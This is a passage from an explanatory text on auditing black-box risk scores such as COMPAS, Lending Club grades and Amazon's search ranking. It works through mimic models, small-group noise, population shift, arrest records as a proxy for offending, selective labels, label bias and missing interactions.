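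Greedy and other sparse methods can flatten the race curve in both models, which hides a small but real gap on race. The absence of a gap in a sparse fit is therefore poor evidence that the gap is false. Chang and colleagues recommend denser methods for revealing possible bias. An auditor with a sparse fit can still add up each person's gaps across a group of correlated inputs to see whether the difference has moved from race to another input.

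### How well a student copies its teacher

A mimic model can fail to copy the black-box model even when it is flexible enough to do so. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this on neural networks that classify images. In one experiment, the student (the mimic) had the same architecture as its teacher (the model it was trained to copy), so a perfect copy was possible. On photographs in 100 categories, the two chose the same category less than 80% of the time, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training data. The highest agreement in any of their image-augmentation trials was 86%, with a group of five networks as the teacher. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, agreement passed 99%.

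Stanton and colleagues tested possible causes of the gap between students and their teachers. Larger students hardly helped, and results were similar with other architectures, a larger image collection and a text task. More varied training images raised agreement slightly. The students often failed to match their teachers even on the training data. Training a smaller network for 5,000 passes through that data instead of 300 raised agreement on it only from 79% to 83%. But agreement reached nearly 100% when the student started from a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training got stuck and could not find a perfect copy, even though one existed.

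*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) also found no connection between a student's size and how well it copies. Yaşar trained students of two sizes from several teachers on photographs in ten categories. Students agreed with their teachers between 95.3% and 95.5% of the time, whatever the pair. Only the larger students gained any accuracy from having a teacher, about 0.2 percentage points, and that gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The teachers were right about 95% of the time, so much of the agreement may come from both networks being right. An earlier version of the study reported bigger gains because Yaşar had chosen the settings using the test images. An auditor makes the same mistake by tuning a mimic model on the records used to report its fidelity.

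The failure that Stanton and colleagues found should matter less for GAMs. A spline GAM trained on squared error has a single best set of predictions, and standard software finds it. If such a mimic model fits the scores badly, the cause is more likely its form, its inputs or the number of records. A large error on the training records suggests that its form is too rigid or an input is missing, and comparing increasingly complex mimics helps separate the two. If the error is small on the training records but large on new ones, the model has fitted noise.

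Overall fidelity can also be high when the mimic model fits badly at the one value the auditor cares about. A GAM that freely fits a separate value for each age has an average error of zero at every age in its training data. If the mimic model's estimates for 18-year-olds are too low on average, its curve is not flexible enough at that age, and at least part of the gap there comes from the audit.

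Stanton and colleagues used a control that auditors could borrow. They trained a second student on a different teacher and measured how well it agreed with the first teacher. It often agreed nearly as well as the student trained on the first teacher. In an audit, the outcome model can serve as this control because it is trained without the black-box model's scores. If its predictions follow those scores almost as closely as the mimic model's do, then the mimic model's fidelity mostly reflects that all the models are predicting the same thing, and it is weak evidence that the mimic model has captured anything specific to the black box.

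### Five mimics of Amazon's search ranking

Rawal and colleagues based their warning about rival mimics on a 2021 investigation by the news organisation The Markup, *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products*. In a search for "cereal", for instance, The Markup found an Amazon brand with four stars and 1,010 reviews ahead of Cap'n Crunch, which had five stars and 14,069 reviews. The reporters collected the first and second products from many searches and trained a random forest to predict which one Amazon had put first.

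Rawal and colleagues trained five mimics on the same data. Two were random forests, one with The Markup's settings and one with the software's defaults. The other three were logistic regressions, one plain, one with an L1 penalty (which sets weak coefficients to zero) and one with an L2 penalty (which shrinks all coefficients). The table shows how often each mimic was right on new pairs and the share of total importance it gave to four of the seven inputs. One input was a column of random numbers.

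| Mimic | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest, The Markup's settings | 69% | 0.853 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Forest, default settings | 69% | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression, L1 | 72% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logistic regression, L2 | 69% | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.245 | 0.018 |

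Rawal and colleagues also explained each mimic with SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs, and again got different rankings. They conclude that Amazon, or anyone else, could blame an audit's findings on the mimic.

The table supports a narrower conclusion. All five mimics put Amazon's brands first, which was The Markup's main finding. They disagree about the rest, and the rest hardly affects the predictions. The Markup reported that knowing only whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive to the site predicted the top spot in seven cases out of ten. The L1 mimic ignores everything except brand, and it has the highest accuracy in the table. (The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the five. Rawal and colleagues explained 283 pairs, and on a test of that size a figure of 70% has a standard error of 2.7 points.)

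The default forest is also unreliable, since it gives a column of random numbers nearly as much importance as brand. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that importance measures for random forests favour inputs with many possible split points, such as random numbers, over inputs with few, such as a yes-or-no question about brand. An auditor could have rejected this mimic on the random column alone. The same check works for a pair of GAMs. A random column should get a flat curve in both models, and the size of the gap between those curves is a rough guide to how large other gaps must be before they deserve attention.

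Separately collected data also support the finding about brands. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recorded real searches through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features, and this advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products get.

Rawal and colleagues offer their own method, Rule of Thumb, as a way to explain the ranking without any mimic. Their equation for it is

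C(x) ≈ F(Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

C(x) is the black-box model's output, fⱼ is a function of one input, G is a constant and F is the logistic function for yes-or-no outputs. Rule of Thumb chooses the functions that best reproduce the outputs. The result is a GAM trained on the black-box model's outputs, so it is a mimic model in the sense used for COMPAS. Rawal and colleagues use "mimic" for a model that then needs a second method, such as SHAP, to explain it. Rule of Thumb skips this second step and the errors it can add. Its solution is also unique under conditions the paper sets out, so two auditors with the same settings should get the same answer. But they could still choose different settings, such as straight lines or more flexible curves for the functions. The table of accuracies leaves out Rule of Thumb, so it does not show how well the method reproduces Amazon's choices.

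Unlike an ordinary GAM, the method hides inputs at random during training, so that any subset of the functions gives a rough estimate of the output. An input therefore gets credit for the information it provides when others are missing, even if it is only a proxy for one of them. This affects how to interpret a new result from Rawal and colleagues, who find that "sold by Amazon" is often the second most important input. They say the earlier analysis with mimics missed this, though two of their own logistic regressions also ranked it second. They take it as a sign that Amazon favours other companies' products when it sells them itself. But Amazon presumably sells most of its own brands too, so the input could be getting credit that belongs to brand. The logistic regressions are better evidence because they estimate the effect of the seller with brand held constant. A more direct check would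 be to refit the models using only pairs in which neither product is an Amazon brand.

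## Thin data, changed populations and faulty outcome records

Once auditors have checked their own models, they can turn to the data. A gap may come from too few people in some group, a population unlike the one the developer trained on, or outcome records that are wrong or incomplete.

### Small groups

Of the 6,172 people in the COMPAS file, about 185 are aged 18 to 20, about 31 are over 70 and 1,175 are women. If a share p of n people re-offend, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n), or 1/√(np(1−p)) in log-odds. The table shows both standard errors at a re-offending rate of 30%, for groups of 35 or more people.

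| People | Standard error | In log-odds | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 17% to 47% |
| 185 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 24% to 37% |
| 1,175 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 27% to 33% |

A gap of 0.5 in log-odds could easily be noise with 35 people, but it is about eight standard errors with 1,175. So the file has enough women to measure the effect of sex, and has too few only for combinations such as women with more than ten earlier offences. Rare outcomes make the log-odds less certain. If 10% of the 35 people re-offend (three or four people), the standard error rises to 0.56.

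These errors are for a rate calculated from one group alone. A GAM also uses data from people of neighbouring ages, which reduces the noise but pulls the estimate towards the rates at those ages.

The developer may have had the same shortage of data. If so, the resulting error is part of the score, as in World A, and will appear in every audit file.

Many fitting methods also pull the estimates for small groups towards the average, to make them less erratic. A simple version adds k imaginary people who re-offend at the average rate:

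estimate = (n × group rate + k × average rate) / (n + k)

Suppose the group's rate is 60%, the average is 40% and k is 50. A developer with 20 people in the group would estimate 46%, and one with 500 would estimate 58%. This makes the score too low for a small high-risk group and too high for a small low-risk one, but always leaves it between the group's rate and the average. If a high-risk group scores below the average, the developer's method of handling small groups cannot be the whole cause.

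A shortage of data in the audit file affects the mimic model less when the visible inputs determine the score, because a single 18-year-old then shows the score for any 18-year-old with the same inputs. COMPAS scores are harder to reproduce. With a typical error of 2 points, an average over 35 people still has a standard error of about 0.34 points.

### Tests for thin data

A learning curve shows how a result changes as the number of records grows. To test a gap among 18-to-20-year-olds, the auditor refits both models many times on random samples of a quarter, half and three-quarters of the file, and records the gap at those ages each time. If the average gap stays the same and only its spread shrinks as the samples grow, a shortage of audit records explains the uncertainty but not the gap. If the average changes, smoothing in the auditor's models probably contributes to the gap.

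The curve has to be for the region in question, because a large change in a small group may have little effect on the overall error. For example, adding 3,000 people barely improved the COMPAS mimic, but the whole improvement could have been among the 3% of people aged 18 to 20. Their typical error would then have fallen from about 2.6 points to 2.0. The small overall change therefore does not show that the file has enough young people.

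A group can also have a steep learning curve without being small. Chen and colleagues note that, with a flexible model, variance may differ between groups because one group's inputs are more varied. A thousand people with very different histories can be harder to learn from than a thousand similar ones.

Pooling is quicker. The auditor merges the ages from 18 to 20 and compares the average score with the outcome rate for all 185 people. The auditor should choose the ages before looking at the gap, because choosing them afterwards exaggerates it. Pooling can also hide gaps at individual ages, because a gap of −0.2 at one age and +0.2 at another would cancel.

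Fresh records from the same court are a stronger test of noise in the audit. If the gap appears again in people who were not in the original file, audit noise is an unlikely cause. But collecting enough records can take years. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 log-odds at a rate of 30% takes about 476 people in the group. If the group is 3% of the file, the auditor needs almost 16,000 records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Broward County scored 11,757 people before trial in 2013 and 2014. At that pace, the auditor would wait nearly three years for new scores and two more for the outcomes.

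None of these tests can detect a shortage of data in the developer's training set. To check for one, the auditor needs the number of training records at each age, which the developer could disclose without revealing the formula. If the region held 1,500 people and the rate were 30%, the standard error would be 0.012, and chance could not plausibly explain a gap of 0.10. With only 20 people, the standard error would be about 0.10, and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

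### When the population changes

A score that was accurate for the population the developer used can be inaccurate for the population the auditor tests, either because the mix of people has changed or because people with the same inputs now have different outcomes.

A score that is right for every combination of its inputs stays right when the mix of people changes, but a simplified score may not. In the invented example with three age bands, the true rates were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30. Suppose a developer fits a straight line in a place where only 10% of people are in the youngest band and 45% are in each of the others. The line gives scores of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.27, which average 0.33, the same as the outcome rate there. In a place with equal numbers in each band, the average score is 0.36 but the outcome rate is 0.40. Age has the same effect on re-offending in both places, but the second has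 a larger share of people in the youngest band, whose rate the line underestimates.

The other kind of change alters the relationship between risk factors and outcomes. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) found in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* that the links between risk factors and later arrest differ between birth cohorts, so models that rely on those factors make large, systematic errors. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* warns that algorithms trained on earlier cohorts may be poorly calibrated for later ones. It found no significant interaction between cohort and either race or sex, so checking a score for racial or gender bias might not reveal the problem.

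If a change raises or lowers everyone's log-odds equally, it alters the outcome model's intercept but not the input curves, so an auditor who looks only at the curves would miss it. Cohort effects are harder to recognise because age almost determines birth year in a file that covers a short period. If people born in the mid-1990s offend less than earlier generations did at the same age, a score trained on those generations will show a gap at the youngest ages. Files from several years can separate the two effects, because a gap due to cohort moves to older ages as those people get older, while a gap due to age stays at the same ages.

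Tan and colleagues found a possible case of an outdated relationship in the Lending Club data. In their outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than for later loans. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its score cautiously, with a lag. Some of the gap may also exist because the lender had to grade each loan before anyone knew its outcome, while the outcome model was trained on those outcomes.

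### Splitting a loss of accuracy in two

With data from both populations, an auditor can measure how much each kind of change matters. Let ℓ be the model's error, and let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be its average error for people with inputs x in the original and the new population. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the people in each. Then

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The part in round brackets changes the mix of people but keeps the old error for each kind of person. The last part then changes the errors while keeping the new mix.

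Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of simple cases and 40% of complex ones in a hospital where 80% of cases are simple. Its overall error is 16%. In a second hospital, only 40% of cases are simple, and the model is wrong for 10% of simple cases and 50% of complex ones, so its overall error is 34%. With the first hospital's error rates and the second hospital's mix of cases, the overall error would have been 28%. So 12 of the 18 extra percentage points come from the mix of patients, and 6 come from a change in outcomes among similar patients.

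Real files have too many combinations of inputs to count like this. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reweights people from the original population to resemble the new one, combines this with a model of the errors, and then divides each part among the individual inputs. In one test, a model trained on general hospital patients predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% for patients with heart failure, mostly because the mix of patients was different. The largest contributions came from two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health. Clinicians found this plausible, because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

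The accuracy of a model of public health insurance coverage fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same inputs had different outcomes in the two states. Feng and colleagues identified annual income as the most important input in that change, and suggest that the cost of living may explain it.

An average loss of accuracy can hide a much larger loss in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a set of tests that looks for such subgroups and then for the inputs that could explain the loss. When the researchers moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency-department visits as a possible explanation. The researchers then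 found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the change in the mix of patients no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup, so the apparent difference between the populations was partly a difference in how the data had been extracted.

SHIFT's results for Nebraska and Louisiana differed from the earlier method's. They indicated that both kinds of change mattered and that demographic inputs could explain them. The earlier method treated age, sex and race as a fixed baseline, so it could not rank them against income. Although the studies also used different samples and addressed different questions, an auditor should not rely on one such ranking.

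SHIFT may also name more inputs as possible explanations when data are scarce. It names an input if it cannot reject the hypothesis that the input explains the loss, and it rejects less often with fewer records. The search for affected subgroups, by contrast, can miss real changes. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each population, it detected a real change in outcomes only 56% of the time.

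Both methods need inputs, outcomes and scores from the two populations, but auditors often have data from only one, as with COMPAS. Substituting another population that seems similar can produce large errors. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict who had a high income, then measured the difference between the shares of men and women it predicted would have one. The true difference was 0.01, but when they used the population of another state, the estimate was off by about 0.13 on average. They propose that the company release synthetic records, or real ones with added noise, that preserve the relationships the auditor needs without exposing individuals. This works only if the company is honest about the data.

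An auditor who obtains the original data can fit the same readable outcome model to both files and subtract the curves to see where the relationship has changed. An auditor with only one file can still look for changes within it. Barenstein left out the people whom ProPublica had included by mistake and found quarterly re-offending rates between 35.2% and 38.4% from the start of 2013 to March 2014. These rates show little sign of drift, but they cover only fifteen months in one county, so they can't show how Broward differs from wherever the developer trained COMPAS.

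Even with a full comparison, auditors cannot always tell whether people's behaviour changed or the way it was recorded did. Feng and colleagues list different outcome definitions and measurement errors among the reasons people with the same inputs may appear to have different outcomes.

### An arrest is not an offence

ProPublica counted a person as a re-offender if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. The file therefore omits offences that never led to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

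The chance of arrest varies widely. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines violent incidents with one offender and one victim that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. When the offender was white, police made an arrest in 73% of murders but only 36% of robberies. The table shows the arrest rates by the offender's race.

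| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 56% | 42% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial difference in arrest rates comes from geography. For simple assault, police made an arrest in 26% of cases in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. Within each city, the rates for black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so the statewide gap was 20 percentage points.

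These figures cover only crimes that the police knew about, so the arrest rates for all crimes are probably lower. Florida is not among the 16 states, so an auditor cannot assume the rates hold in Broward County. The rates are also per incident, whereas an audit records whether a person has any new arrest. If arrests are independent, someone who commits three assaults has about a 59% chance of at least one arrest at Memphis's rate and a 90% chance at Nashville's. Frequent offenders are therefore more likely to have a recorded arrest than occasional ones.

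For drug offences the racial difference goes the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An auditor therefore needs to know which offences the arrest records contain before assuming that the records exaggerate or understate one group's offending.

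### How a perfect score produces a gap

When the police miss some offences, even a perfect score will show a gap. The size of the gap depends on the true re-offending rate and the share of re-offenders the police catch. The table gives invented examples in which the police never arrest anyone by mistake. The last two rows use the arrest rates from Nashville and Memphis.

| Group | True rate and score | Share caught | Recorded rate | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
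| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 0.60 | 75% | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.61 |
| Older | 0.30 | 75% | 0.225 | +0.075 | +0.39 |
| City A | 0.40 | 54% | 0.216 | +0.184 | +0.88 |
| City B | 0.40 | 26% | 0.104 | +0.296 | +1.75 |

The two age groups have different gaps even though the police are equally likely to catch offenders in both. Centring the curves would remove the average gap but not the difference between the groups. In the two cities, the recorded outcomes make one group appear twice as risky as the other, and the perfect score looks biased against the city where police make fewer arrests.

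A score trained on arrests may show no gap. If the developer's records and the auditor's contain the same errors, the score will match the recorded outcomes and both will be wrong about offending. Faulty records can cause a gap only if the score does not reproduce at least some of the errors in the audit data, perhaps because the developer used convictions instead of arrests or trained the model in a place with different policing.

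Auditors can rarely count the missing offences, but they can work out how many it would take to explain a gap. If the average score in a group is 0.40 and the recorded rate is 0.30, missed offences explain the whole gap only if the police missed one re-offender in four. The arrest rates above make that quite possible. If the score were 0.90, the police would have to have missed two in three. If the score is lower than the recorded rate, missed offences cannot be the cause, unless the auditor is comparing centred curves and the police missed more offences in other groups.

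The 2020 study by Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova applies similar reasoning to error rates in the COMPAS data. It uses α for the share of a group who re-offended without an arrest. For simplicity, it assumes that the records for black defendants are complete and asks what would happen if the white defendants' true re-offending rate were just as high, which requires α = 0.12. The researchers do not know whether COMPAS gave these hidden re-offenders high or low scores, so they calculate the extremes. For the false positive rate, the share of non-re-offenders with a medium or high score, the limits are

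(p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) and p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

Here p₀₀ is the share of the group with no new arrest and a low score, and p₀₁ is the share with no new arrest and a higher score. With ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for white defendants would be between 5% and 29%, compared with a recorded 23%. The recorded rate for black defendants is 45%, so that disparity would remain. But the share of higher-scoring white defendants who really re-offended could be from 59% to 94%. The recorded share for black defendants is 63%, so missing arrests could reverse which group has the higher share.

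### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Some outcomes are missing because of an earlier decision. A court learns whether a defendant offends before trial only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the similar example of banks, which never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

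Suppose 100 defendants have identical inputs in the audit data, and 40 of them would re-offend if released. Half have a stable home, which the judge knows but which is missing from both the score's inputs and the audit data. Of those with a stable home, 20% would re-offend, compared with 60% of the rest. The judge releases all 50 defendants with a stable home and 10 of the others. Of these 60, 16 re-offend, or 27%. A score of 0.40 is therefore right for the full group of 100 but has a gap of +0.13 among those released.

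The gap depends on the judge using relevant information that the score lacks. If the score included housing, its average among the 60 released would also be 27%, and there would be no gap. Without that information, the auditor can only work out a range for the re-offending rate among all 100 people. The rate would be 16% if none of the 40 detained people would have re-offended, and 56% if all of them would have. An average score anywhere in this range could be correct.

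*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model only on people with known outcomes can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the loans they approved, a practice known as reject inference. An auditor should treat the filled-in values as estimates rather than observations, since they come from another model with its own assumptions.

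De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything the judge knew. For example, if judges never release people with a certain kind of record, the sample has nobody like them to give extra weight to. They suggest using the decisions themselves as evidence where experts consistently agree. This assumes that the experts are right, which is doubtful when the purpose of the audit is to find bias in the system.

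A model's scores can also determine which data it is later trained on. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which a model accepts people whose score is at least zero. Everyone it accepts has the same input and the same outcome, so retraining on them makes the score more extreme each time, up to the highest value the developer allows. The data that could correct the score would come from the people the model rejects.

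Auditors can use differences between judges to test for selection. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, they can compare the gap for strict judges' defendants with the gap for lenient judges' defendants. If the gap shrinks as the release rate approaches 100%, it probably comes from selection. This is an instrumental-variable strategy. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists such strategies among the existing approaches to the problem.

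The COMPAS file has a related problem. ProPublica kept people without a new arrest only if it could follow them for two years outside jail or prison. According to Barenstein, about one in ten of those scored before mid-January 2014 did not meet this condition. ProPublica kept people with a new arrest no matter how long they had been free. This difference probably raises the recorded re-offending rate most for people who served long sentences.

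### The mistake in ProPublica's file

ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for two full years. It kept these people if they had been arrested again and removed them if they had not. Barenstein found that this left 998 extra re-offenders in a file of 7,214 people. The recorded re-offending rate was 45.1% instead of 36.2%, and it was too high at every COMPAS score from 1 to 10. The 6,172 records that Tan and colleagues used seem to have the same fault, since 45.5% of the people in them re-offended.

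The false positive rate did not change when Barenstein removed the extra people, because it depends only on people who did not re-offend. The mistake might also have little effect on most input curves. Adding re-offenders at random multiplies everyone's odds of re-offending by the same number, here 3,251/2,253, or 1.44, which raises the outcome model's intercept by 0.37 log-odds and leaves its curves unchanged. The extra people did have similar scores to the other re-offenders (62% had a medium or high score, compared with 63%).

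ProPublica's file gives people's ages in April 2016, so anyone listed as 19 turned 18 after the cut-off of 1 April 2014. If COMPAS scored them as adults, it did so after that date, and the file includes them only if the police arrested them again. Nearly every adult listed as 19 is therefore a re-offender because of how ProPublica built the file. This affects one of the two ages at which the COMPAS curves differ most. An auditor can correct the problem by removing everyone scored after the cut-off and recalculating ages as of the date of scoring.

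Many researchers had used the file before Barenstein noticed the mistake, although a basic plot shows it. The re-offending rate is 35.2% for people scored in the first quarter of 2014, 99.1% for those scored in the second and 100% after that. Auditors should plot the outcome rate against every date and administrative code in their data before fitting any model.

Other errors in the file are probably less serious. ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. If the mismatched people were given other people's outcomes at random, a true rate of 60% would become 59.4%. Mistakes concentrated in one group could distort that group's rate more. Barenstein also could not tell whether the file includes crimes by people who had moved to another state.

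### Biased outcomes and missing columns

Biased records can cause a gap even if the developer and the auditor both use them, because the auditor's outcome model includes race and sex, while the black-box model may not.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much bias a model inherits from its labels, the outcomes it learns to predict. They consider an algorithm that scores university applications and ask how its scores would change if the same application appeared to come from a man instead of a woman. If B is the error in the label, and it depends only on the applicant's gender, then

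bias with faulty labels = bias with correct labels + (average B for men − average B for women) × D

D is the change in the probability, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man when the application switches from female to male. If the inputs reveal nothing about gender, D is zero and the model cannot learn the labels' bias. If they reveal it completely, D is 1 and the model learns all of the bias.

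The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted b from women's. The model had no gender column, but D was still 0.912 because the text of the applications revealed applicants' gender. According to the formula, this adds 1.82 points of bias in favour of men when b = 1.

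In an audit, the outcome model has D = 1 for race and sex because it has a column for each. A black-box model without those columns can inherit only the part of the bias that its other inputs reveal, and the mimic model will tend to attribute that part to those other inputs. The mimic and outcome models can therefore have a gap on race, and smaller gaps in the opposite direction on related inputs, although both learned from the same biased arrests. The auditor can test for this by refitting both models without race and sex and checking whether the gaps on the related inputs shrink.

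The formula is only a rough guide for arrest data because it assumes that the error depends on the group alone. Arrest rates in Memphis and Nashville show that the error also depends on the place.

A missing input can produce the same gap as a biased label. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, the model favoured women by 0.67 points even when the researchers had added no bias to the scores. Models with more information about the applicants, including past academic performance, had almost no such bias. The researchers conclude that the first model had used gender as a stand-in for information it lacked. They suggest that a hiring algorithm at Amazon, which reportedly marked down CVs containing the word "women's", may also have lacked job-related information that is correlated with gender. The usual explanation is that the hiring records were biased.

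## Black boxes that are simpler or more complex than the outcomes require

Even with plenty of data and accurate outcome records, a score can differ from the outcomes because its formula has the wrong shape. In World C, a straight line could not fit a risk that fell steeply and then levelled off. A formula with several inputs can also be wrong because it leaves out interactions between them, and the error may then appear in the curve for a single input.

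### How a missing interaction reaches a single curve

In an invented county, 20% of people re-offend, except that 60% of young people with many earlier offences do. Age and record matter only in combination. Half of the people are young, half have many offences, and the two are unrelated, so each combination makes up a quarter of the file. (The example adds up probabilities instead of log-odds to keep the arithmetic short.)

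A developer who fits a formula without interactions by least squares gets a starting value of 0.10, plus 0.20 for youth and 0.20 for many offences. The last column of the table shows the same kind of formula from a developer in another county, where each type of person re-offends at the same rate as in the first county but only 10% of people have many offences.

| | Outcome rate | Score fitted in this county | Score fitted in the other county |
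| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, few offences | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Older, many offences | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Young, few offences | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Young, many offences | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

An auditor who compares the first developer's score with the outcomes, using two GAMs without interactions, finds no gap, because the outcome model leaves out interactions just as the score does and has the same error. If the auditor allows interactions and moves as much as possible into the single-input curves, as Lengerich and colleagues recommend, the curves for age and record still match. The models differ only in the interaction table, where the outcome model has entries of plus or minus 0.10 and the mimic model has zeros.

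The second developer's score produces a gap in the age curve. When the two inputs are unrelated, the best number for youth is the size of the joint effect (0.40) times the share of people with many offences, which is 0.20 in the auditor's county but 0.04 in the developer's. The score is 0.18 too low for young people with many offences and 0.02 too high for other young people, but to the auditor it would seem too low for young people in general.

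When both of the auditor's models have the same form, a missing interaction produces a gap in a single curve only if the two populations also differ or the models divide the joint effect differently between curves and interactions. This applies to the suggestion by Tan and colleagues that COMPAS lowers the risk scores of all very young people because it handles interactions badly.

### When the mimic is the simpler model

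The opposite problem arises when the black-box model uses interactions and the mimic model cannot. Suppose a score is 0.50 for young people with few offences and for older people with many, and 0.10 for everyone else. The average score is 0.30 in both age groups and at both offence levels. A mimic model without interactions therefore fits flat curves for age and offences, and predicts 0.30 for everybody.

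The auditor would conclude that the score ignores both inputs, although changing either one moves every person's score by 0.40. If youth does raise re-offending, the outcome model's age curve will slope upwards, and the resulting gap between the two models will be correct about averages but misleading about every individual.

The auditor can detect this problem from the mimic's own error. A mimic without interactions copies either of the two developers' simple scores exactly. Here its typical error is 0.20, which drops to zero when the auditor adds the interaction.

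### Fitting mimics of rising complexity

An auditor can test this by fitting a series of mimics to the same scores and measuring each one's error on records it has not seen. The series starts with a linear model, followed by a GAM, a GAM with interactions between pairs of inputs, and a random forest, which can also represent interactions among three or more inputs. A large drop in error from the linear model to the GAM suggests that the score curves or jumps along some inputs. A drop after adding pairwise interactions suggests that the score contains interactions. If only the forest reduces the error, the score may contain higher-order interactions, or jumps that the GAM smoothed over.

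Tan and colleagues report these errors for three scores whose form is at least partly known.

| Score and scale | Linear | GAM | GAM with pairs | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop-and-Frisk, 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |

The Stop-and-Frisk result is the clearest. The linear mimic had no error, so no interaction or hidden input is needed to explain the scores in that file. It also recovered the exact weights, which are 3 for a suspicious object, 1 for the sights and sounds of criminal activity and 1 for a suspicious bulge, and gave zero to the other inputs. The conditions were very favourable, though, because Tan and colleagues produced the scores themselves by applying the published rule to 126,457 stops from 2012. The scores therefore had no noise, and the file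 had every input.

For Lending Club, the error falls by a fifth when the mimic can use curves and by only 3% more when it can use pairs. The company's rules fit this pattern. According to Lending Club's prospectus of September 2008, each loan started at a sub-grade based on the borrower's FICO score, a common US credit score. The company then lowered the sub-grade for other features of the application. For example, a loan to a borrower with a FICO score of 700 started at B2, and a request for $5,000 with four recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see the borrower's credit report) lowered it to B4.

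Several of these adjustments are highly nonlinear. Up to three credit inquiries in six months did not change a loan's grade, but ten lowered it by 20 sub-grades. The rules also contain an interaction between the requested amount and the loan's grade, because the company compared the amount with a limit that depended on the grade. A request for $10,000 lowered an A loan by two sub-grades and a D loan by five.

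These rules would let an auditor with all six inputs reproduce the grades almost perfectly, so something else must explain the remaining error of 2.5 sub-grades. Rounding to whole sub-grades could account for only about 0.3. Perhaps the audit file lacked one of the inputs, or the company changed its grading rules between 2007 and 2011, and a mimic trained on a mixture of two formulas can't match either. The company did change at least its rules for who could borrow. In June 2008, Lending Club's *Form S-1* gave the maximum ratio of debt payments to income as 30%, and by September the limit was 25%.

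The Chicago pattern is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues suggest that the formula may be very simple, because the linear mimic does almost as well as the GAM. The New York Times analysis *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) supports this, reporting that a linear regression predicted the scores very accurately, with about 40 points less for every extra decade of age. But a plain sum of the visible inputs would not explain why the forest's error is 15% lower than that of the GAM with pairs.

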